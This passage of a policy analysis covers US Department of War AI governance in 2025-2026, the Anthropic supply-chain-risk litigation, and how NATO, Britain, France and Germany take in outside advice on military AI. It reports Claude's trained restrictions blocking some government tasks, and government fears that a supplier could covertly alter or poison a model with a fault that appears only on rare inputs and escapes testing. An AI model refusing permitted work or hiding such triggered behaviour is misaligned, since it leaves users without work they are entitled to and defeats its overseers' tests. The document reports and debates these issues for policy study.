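Other documents also retain parts of the older approach. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo issued weeks before the strategy, directs agencies to the Pathway and the weapons directive as existing guidelines. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and the Department's earlier adoption strategy as its authority. Defense One warned that leaving older commitments on human control in place without explanation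 could lead commanders to interpret them differently or ignore them. Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum but set no deadline.

The June memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum does not specify whose objectives these are, but its emphasis on the chain of command makes it fairly clear that they are the chain of command's. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects units from losing their software in the middle of an operation, but a supplier that discovers a serious fault may need permission to fix it.

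Kane and Chaudhry complain that the President named no office to take charge of assurance and directed no money to it. He did assign one important part of the work, giving the Secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. Publication is required only "where appropriate". The wider complaint about capacity is harder to answer. Hegseth cut the staff of the Department's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. By August 2026 the Department had also missed deadlines Congress had set for a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee.

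### What became of the orders

The objectivity benchmarks were due on 9 April 2026, but the Department does not appear to have published any. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent, guidance for buying language models that the Department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued on 20 October. The guidance carries out a July 2025 presidential order against "woke AI", which requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It contains three templates. One helps an office decide what information it needs, another tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third supplies contract language.

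This documentation can describe how a supplier trained a model to be neutral without showing the buyer how often the model is wrong. The guidance may also not cover the most important systems, since the budget office's neutrality rules exclude models used on national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Buyers could therefore ask more about the objectivity of an assistant that drafts job descriptions than of one that helps to rank targets.

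The Department has made some progress towards real tests. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in March the Department's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that would test each new model against predefined benchmarks when its supplier releases it. A 30-day rule can hardly work safely without such software.

The "any lawful use" clause was due on 8 July. An undated law-firm analysis on LexBlog described its wording as "not yet publicly released", and no standard text seems to have appeared since. The Department has still insisted on the clause's substance when dealing with suppliers.

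The first demonstrations of the seven projects were due a day later. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The Department may have shown some of them in private, but the strategy intended them as examples for the whole Department, and private demonstrations would do little to serve that purpose.

Model delivery was uneven. On 1 May the Department increased the number of authorised suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Models reached the GenAI.mil portal more slowly. Hegseth announced in January that Grok was coming to the Department's networks, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models were added to the portal only on 31 August. Both were cleared for sensitive unclassified data,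 not for the "all classification levels" in the strategy. An official told Vincent that the Department was "moving at wartime speed". The delay, nearly eight months after Hegseth created a board to waive requirements, suggests that requirements were not the only obstacle.

### Who was asked, and what the public can see

Hegseth's memorandum contains no sign of a public consultation, whereas the Board had at least held listening sessions in 2019. He put the new definition into effect as soon as he announced it. He announced the strategy at a private company run by Elon Musk, who also ran the company behind Grok. That does not show that Musk influenced the text, but the venue fit poorly with Hegseth's argument there that suppliers' preferences should not shape military AI.

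The administration has a serious answer to complaints about consultation. In the June memorandum, the President attributes public trust in the armed forces to an unbroken chain of accountability that begins with "our democratic process". Voters elected a President who promised faster adoption of AI, he appointed Hegseth with the Senate's consent, and Hegseth gave the order. By this reasoning, a listening session at Stanford would add the views of a few dozen unelected people.

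But consultation can improve a rule without taking the decision away from elected leaders. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, published a draft contract clause that would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". Privacy and civil liberties groups commented, and the next draft left the requirement out. EPIC (2026), one of those groups, acknowledged the change but still objected to the rules on "unbiased AI". The agency issued a version for immediate use by 1 October that incorporated some public comments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The same administration therefore consulted the public on civilian AI contracts within a year. Military contracts involve more secrets, but the wording of a standard clause doesn't have to be secret.

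Accountability through elections also requires voters to know what officials did. The strategy is public, apart from a classified annex, but it does not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish its waivers or the AI office to publish its measures of speed and impact. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for advanced commercial models that the Department uses, along with voluntary guidance for large suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

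The AI office has become less transparent. In November 2026 the Department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after the President ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the government's term more aspirational than accurate. The new name does not change any regulation, and Stanley, who still leads the office, said its programmes would continue "uninterrupted".

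The changes to the office's website matter more. The Department of War used to list the office's programme directors, including Maven's, and a deputy for policy. Vincent found that by late November the leadership page showed only Stanley and his principal deputy. Spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, but an anonymous source said its previous director had left the post and several other senior roles were vacant.

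Savan Kong, formerly the Department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A former military official argued that a lack of transparency creates a real risk that someone will misuse the technology. The office was still rebuilding its site, so some of the information may return. The Department may have security reasons for withholding the name of the officer in charge of a targeting system, although it published the previous director's name on the old site.

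## Anthropic against the Department of War

The "any lawful use" clause led to a public break between the Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Two federal courts have since ruled on the Department's actions after Anthropic refused the clause. In August 2026 a court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, and in September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department under a different law.

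### A contract with two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Department's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

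Anthropic restricted Claude partly through training, which shapes which requests the model will carry out, and partly through a usage policy. The policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for attack, and launches the strike. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy on the Department's systems or see how the Department used the model.

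In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

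Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei presented the limits as a matter of "how these particular models behave". But Anthropic also gave the court a moral reason for keeping them, saying that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values".

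The Department had its own reasons to worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to delay an operation for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

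Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

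The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

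### Two laws, one label

Hegseth's finding relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both statutes let him exclude a supplier from certain information technology purchases if he finds in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They define "supply chain risk" differently.

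| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
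| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lawfare recounts that Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service had used malware on a USB drive to get into the Department's classified networks. Neither statute obviously fit an American company that openly refused a contract term.

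The formal designation was also much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers told the San Francisco court that the designation under section 3252 did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial dealings. Contractors could not have known this in February. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

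### The San Francisco ruling: punishment for speech

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, violating the First Amendment.

Under the legal test, Anthropic first had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The Department's own documents supplied much of the evidence. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in a post. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly.

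The government's best evidence was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the designation came only after he refused the contract term. Lin answered that the two limits had also existed for years without anyone in the Department calling them a security risk. No document mentioned such a risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government's lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said. Lin found this reasoning flawed, because signing the contract would not then have removed the danger.

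Lin was equally unconvinced by the technical case. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Department has deployed it, and that a deployed model does not change. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company must train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before using. The government offered no rebuttal and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

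The Department's worry deserves a little more credit on this point than Lin gave it in her ruling. Testers who try a model on realistic tasks will find most open refusals, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only in response to a rare input. Lin decided on the evidence before her, and the government had not argued in any detail that its tests were inadequate. If the tests are inadequate, the Department has the same problem with every supplier, and excluding one doesn't solve it.

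The procedure was also poor. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The file contains no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. She pointed to conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage, including the threat to declare Anthropic essential and later talks about using its new Mythos model for government cybersecurity.

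She did reject one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said repeatedly that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

### The Washington ruling: what Anthropic does, not why

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Department's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

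Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They began with the words of the 2018 law. "Manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. On that reading, a supplier creates a supply chain risk if it might control a product so that it doesn't work as the government wants. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

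The majority then applied this to training. Anthropic says openly that it trains Claude to follow a written constitution, with principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the San Francisco record suggests that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The lack of an off switch did not help Anthropic either, because the Department needs new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each of them.

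The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no good alternative, because checking how each main contractor used Claude would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty". On speech, they found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. On procedure, they held that urgency justified acting first. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's response, and upheld its decision in June.

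Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which together describe hidden, hostile acts. She considered Anthropic's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms neither hidden nor hostile. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

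The two rulings disagree mainly about motive. Lin concluded that public criticism caused the designation, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the refused clause caused the exclusion. Both courts had Michael's memo, which mentions the criticism and the clause. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law mentions an adversary and the 2018 law does not. Lin also reviewed more government actions, including the President's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are much harder to explain as protecting military software.

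Just Security argues that courts have strong reasons to defer to the Department if it concludes that a model is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but much weaker reasons if it uses a security label as a punishment. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply here, because the Department may have been doing both.

The majority's strongest point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have reused "adversary". But every company that sells a general-purpose model trains it to decline some requests, and so controls it in a way that may deny the government a function. On the majority's reading, the definition would therefore exclude hardly anyone, and the choice of whom to designate would rest mainly with the Secretary. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court,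 similarly argues that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Until the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin has set aside the other designation.

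### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department that reportedly included a "safety layer". In a message to staff, later published by the press, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about it. Amodei had just lost the Department's business to a competitor, so his account of the terms is not neutral.

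Google, OpenAI and xAI all now have models on GenAI.mil. This shows that the Department could find suppliers on terms it accepted, but not that their models will do everything the law permits.

An "any lawful use" clause overrides a supplier's usage policy, but the model may still refuse a request that an officer has a contractual right to have answered, because of its training, or separate software may block the request. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, such refusals matter for Anthropic's competitors. If training a model to decline a task can count as manipulating it, a company that accepted the clause is safe only as long as the Department is satisfied with its model.

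The strength of a limit also depends on its wording. Suppose a supplier agrees to all lawful uses, and the contract adds that the Department will not use the model in autonomous weapons where its own policy requires human control. The Department could loosen this limit by changing its policy. The supplier would get a firmer promise if the contract fixed the policy as it stood at signing. Anthropic's two exceptions, by contrast, would have applied even to uses that both the law and the Department's policy allowed.

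### Elected officials or technology executives

The Department's central argument is about democracy. Americans elect Congress, which decides what the armed forces may not do, and a President, whose appointees choose among the remaining options. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes away an option that elected officials had left open. Voters who dislike Hegseth's decisions can vote against the President who appointed him, but they have no way to remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic's leaders of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and contrasted the American people with "unelected tech executives".

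If each of eight suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might have to check which model a contractor had built into a system before using that system. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty, which arises when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Amodei himself wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

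The argument is weakest where the law has not caught up with the technology. An agency might lawfully hold a file of phone locations and purchases for each of 250 million Americans. If an analyst needed an hour to study one file, and so could study about 2,000 a year, the agency would need 125,000 analysts to study every file in a year. A model could summarise them all in days. The law might be the same in both cases, but the shortage of analysts had protected most people. Congress never had to consider that protection, so it never voted to remove it.

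Silence from Congress therefore does not amount to consent. But somebody has to decide what happens until Congress acts, and an elected President has a better claim to fill that gap in the law than a supplier's chief executive does.

That claim is less persuasive for autonomous weapons. The main American rules on them are in the Department's own directive, which its leaders can revise or waive. An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets the Department expand some of its own rights without asking Congress or the seller. The bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would have reduced this problem by putting some of the limits into statute.

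Anthropic has more authority on one of its two limits than on the other. Its claim that Claude is too unreliable to select and attack targets is a technical judgement, which the Department could test and might prove wrong. A company should disclose such a limit, just as a manufacturer should say so if it knows its crane is unsafe above ten tonnes, and doing so is not an attack on democracy. The claim that a democracy should not use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens is a political judgement, on which Anthropic has no special expertise.

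Even the first claim has a weakness. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions by telephone, though its approval would not make an unreliable model reliable. The company may have had unusual cases in mind, such as defence against incoming missiles, where a mistake would endanger fewer people. But an offer to approve exceptions one at a time looks more like a veto than a fixed limit does, and it gave Hegseth's accusation some basis.

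Secrecy weakens both sides. Elections are a poor check on classified surveillance or targeting, and Anthropic could not have made up for that because it could not see what the Department did with Claude. It would have had to rely on the Department's word, a leak or a remark from a contractor. The public learned more from the lawsuit, because the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket, including months of emails in which Michael and Amodei argued over the limits.

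A company also has the right to refuse a sale, and doing so does not overrule anyone if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Even Thayer, who filed the only brief for the government, accepts that a company may "decline its business". As Lawfare noted, the government had some reason to worry about whether Anthropic was a dependable supplier, but ordinary purchasing rules already allowed it to stop buying.

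The Department would reply that Anthropic wanted to keep selling with conditions attached, rather than simply decline, and that Claude was already inside contractors' products, where an officer could run into those conditions unexpectedly. That is a good reason to remove Claude from military systems, but not to stop a contractor from using it in its civilian business or to cut off agencies with no role in national security. And if elected lawmakers are to set the limits, the Secretary also needed authority from Congress for his ban on commercial dealings, which he did not have.

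Hegseth wrote the clause and Anthropic's leaders chose the two exceptions without consulting the public, although Anthropic had earlier experimented with public input into a model's rules. Each side then claimed to be defending democracy, Hegseth by invoking the American people and Amodei by warning that AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The Department has the stronger claim to decide, since its leaders answer to an elected President. But a vote for a President is very weak evidence of what Americans think about autonomous weapons.

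### Who else sought a say

People who were not parties to the case could try to influence it by filing written arguments, called friend-of-the-court briefs. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 briefs for Anthropic and one for the Department, filed by Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute.

Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, investors, and technology trade associations. Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense, filed jointly with a think tank. Because so many former defence leaders supported Anthropic, it is hard to describe the case as a dispute between the military and Silicon Valley, although none of those leaders was still responsible for running a war.

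Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities while both companies were supplying the Department. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. The trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

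The fifteen-to-one ratio does not measure public opinion, because nobody selected these groups to represent the country and most of them needed a lawyer to take part. The court rejected a one-page brief from James Lakner and a late one from the Human Flag Association. The judges were also deciding whether the Department had legal authority to exclude a supplier, so a brief could be right about the morality of autonomous warfare and still give them no reason to rule either way.

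Several of the same supporters filed again in the autumn. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Panetta, former officials and the theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. The theologians argued that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching. These filings were stakeholder input in the broad sense, and probably the widest range of outside opinion formally submitted on military AI since the 2019 consultation, but they went to judges rather than to the officials who write the contracts.

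### Making models replaceable

Much of the conflict came from the Department's dependence on Claude. The Department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that tracing every contractor's use of it would be slow and expensive. If the Department could replace a model in a week, it would have less to fear from a supplier's refusal and less reason to respond with threats.

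The documented interfaces that Hegseth's January strategy requires and the larger number of suppliers on classified networks should help, but connecting a new model is easier than the rest of the work of switching models.

An intelligence office that had used Claude for a year to summarise intercepted messages would have written instructions that suit Claude, measured how often it leaves out something important, and learned which summaries to double-check. A replacement might take an afternoon to connect and make fewer mistakes overall, but miss different things, while the staff would still be checking for Claude's errors. To be ready to switch safely, the office would need to keep a set of messages with known correct summaries, test a second model on them regularly, and have analysts practise with both models. It would have to pay for two models and get security approval for each, so this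 makes sense mainly for important systems.

The Department could also require its main contractors to keep a list of where they use each model. Such a list would have answered the majority's point about a "granular inquiry" into every use of Claude. Officials could then have removed the model first from systems where a refusal would be dangerous, and later from those where it would only be inconvenient.

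Replaceable models would make it easier for a company to refuse a sale, because its refusal would no longer put an operation at risk. They would also make the refusal less effective as a safeguard, since the Department could move to the supplier with the fewest conditions. Anyone who wants a firm limit on mass surveillance or autonomous attack would then have to persuade Congress, whose rules would apply to whichever model the Department bought.

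## How NATO, Britain, France and Germany bring in outside voices

The outsiders who supported Anthropic could address only judges, and only after the dispute had begun. NATO, Britain and France each run a standing body through which outsiders can comment on military AI earlier. In Germany, the aircraft maker Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European fighter that would fly with drones and share a data network with them.

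The allies' principles resemble the American ones, but their advisory bodies have less in common. NATO's 2021 strategy commits members to lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The Lieber Institute notes that Britain published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022, the same month as the Pathway. The British policy's five principles are human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

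| Body | Who sits on it | When it advises | Power | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, 2022 | One nominee from each ally | While NATO turns its principles into standards | Guides NATO's own bodies; allies may ignore it | A summary of its mandate and some announcements |
| Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, 2021 | Officials, academics, industry and a campaigner | While the ministry writes and carries out policy | Advice only | Minutes, since 2023 |
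| France's defence ethics committee, 2020 | 18 people whom the minister appoints | When the minister or a senior official asks, or its president picks a topic | Advice only | Opinions, if the minister agrees |
| German FCAS forum, 2019 | Airbus, Fraunhofer, officials, researchers, a theologian and a writer | While engineers are still designing the aircraft | Proposals only | Minutes and papers on a website |

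### Who chooses the members

The organisations that receive the advice largely decide who gives it. When it was founded, the NATO board was open to nominees from universities, companies and civil society as well as government (NATO, 2022), but a critic can join only if a government nominates one.

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel includes a critic, Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list him at the December 2025 meeting with an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, several academics and Merel Ekelhof of the US AI office, who attends in a personal capacity. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, called the body a "hybrid panel" when questioning one of its members in Parliament, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s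 Committee* (2023).

France's rules for its defence ethics committee favour insiders. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019) requires the president to come from outside the ministry's active staff, but lets the heads of the armed forces, procurement and administration propose eight of the other members. Of the 18 people listed as members since 2023, at least eight are serving or retired officers or ministry officials. The others include a neurologist and the head of a bank's foundations, but nobody from a human rights or disarmament group. Members may, however, see classified information, which participants in a public consultation could not.

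The German forum has the most varied membership. The FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* lists the writer Nora Bossong, a theologian, a foreign ministry official and several think-tank researchers who study autonomous weapons. It also lists the head of FCAS at Airbus, the chief architect and the project's campaign manager. Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System* describes participation by "society as a whole" as crucial, and says this should come through political foundations, universities and think tanks.

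All of this is stakeholder input. None of the British, French or German members is there as an ordinary citizen or to represent civilians in places where these forces might fight.

### What the advice changed

The clearest effect is in France. The Comité d’éthique de la défense's 2021 opinion, *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie des systèmes d’armes létaux*, separated fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA, in French initials) from weapons that have autonomous functions but stay under human control (SALIA). The armed forces ministry used the same two categories in March 2026. Its reply to a member of parliament, in the Assemblée nationale's *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*, says France wants to ban fully autonomous systems that cannot be guaranteed to comply with international law, and to regulate the rest.

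The committee probably did not originate the ban. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that when the committee delivered its opinion, the ministry wanted to study the text before commenting but already condemned fully autonomous weapons. The committee more likely contributed the second category, which gave the ministry a name for the autonomy it wanted to keep.

The ban is also narrow, because the ministry described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules for using lethal force, beyond the limits people first set. Twelve drones that hunt for rocket launchers inside an area set by a commander do not do that, so France could probably field them. But École de guerre économique's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a report from a French business school, defines lethal autonomous weapons (SALA, in French) as weapons that select and engage targets without sufficient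 human intervention. Under that definition, the same drones might be illegal.

The committee's 2021 opinion did not cover software that only supports decisions, much as the American weapons directive does not cover Maven. Its 2025 opinion, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers all military uses of AI. Under its nine principles and twelve recommendations, each system needs defined uses for which it has been tested, and commanders should be able to adjust its level of automation. Operators must be free to reject the system's suggestions, and their doubts should be treated as legitimate. The committee opposed banning any line of research in advance, because French forces need to understand weapons an enemy may use, including those French forces could not use themselves.

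No ministry decision can yet be traced to the 2025 opinion. It came too late to influence the main one, the minister's adoption in January 2024 of a strategy to accelerate military AI. The committee's president, Bernard Pêcheur, told deputies in December 2025 that all seven of its opinions were public and that the next would concern high-intensity combat, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025). The minister's power to withhold opinions has therefore not mattered so far. The committee is more limited by the bar on examining questions directly tied to military operations, which prevents it from reviewing actual strikes.

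Outside influence is harder to trace in Britain. The UK Ministry of Defence writes on its page *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel* that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the 2022 principles. This is the ministry's own account, and without an earlier draft, outsiders cannot tell which words the panel changed.

The panel seems to have had less say over JSP 936, the directive that turns the principles into instructions for staff. In May 2024 officials asked for advice on carrying it out "rather than taking feedback on the text", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The ministry had been working on the document for more than a year, so members may have commented on earlier versions. The ministry published the first part that November.

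JSP 936 has one advantage over the American Pathway. It requires the ministry's AI to follow the principles, according to AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), whereas Department officials understood the American tenets as important but not as rules. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that by 2025 every major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The Americans had also completed these appointments early, but this proved a poor indicator of the state of their projects.

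Outsiders had their most visible success in Britain in reducing the secrecy around the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel. When the panel began work in March 2021, the ministry planned to disclose its existence later but had not set a date, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). Independent members repeatedly asked for more openness. The ministry was still refusing to publish minutes in August 2023, when the campaign group Drone Wars UK used *Military AI* (2023) to release papers it had obtained under freedom of information law. Less than four weeks later, officials told the panel that they wanted to publish its minutes routinely. A House of Lords committee had also been asking about the panel, so the campaigners cannot take all the credit.

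Those minutes show that the panel meets too rarely. The ministry had planned quarterly meetings, which would have meant about 20 by the end of 2025, but the December meeting was only the eleventh and the first since February. Members asked to meet more often. The chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair, and the ministry had not confirmed a permanent replacement.

They still had plenty to discuss, because officials wanted help updating the 2022 policy. Members advised them to consider the ethical risks of not using AI, and to give people real ways to disagree with a machine. A guest speaker, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that a false output from targeting software causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so the ministry should focus on whether users can challenge the software. In the discussion that followed, somebody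 warned that armed forces may gradually reshape human checks to suit the machines, so that people keep their formal role but have less and less to decide.

No change can be shown for NATO. The board's main planned product was a certification standard, a set of checks that project teams could use to see whether their process follows the six principles. Work began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of the year. A senior official, David van Weel, repeated that deadline in late November, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). NATO does not appear to have published the standard since. It had promised to draw on good practice from civil society, but nobody can check whether it did without the text. Even a finished standard would be voluntary for allies, and the board's mandate forbids it to create "unnecessary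 barriers" to adoption. The principles are still in use, and members of the British panel wanted the refreshed policy to emphasise them.

The German forum started earliest in the life of a system, as its experts first met in September 2019, when the aircraft was decades from service, according to the defence publisher Janes. In the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), Airbus engineers applied an EU checklist for trustworthy AI to eight planned uses. Airbus then paid for a demonstrator, software that lets people work through the ethical and legal problems of a military scenario. In March 2023 the group used it to discuss object recognition in targeting and asked whether a system has to understand a legal rule or only comply with it, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023).

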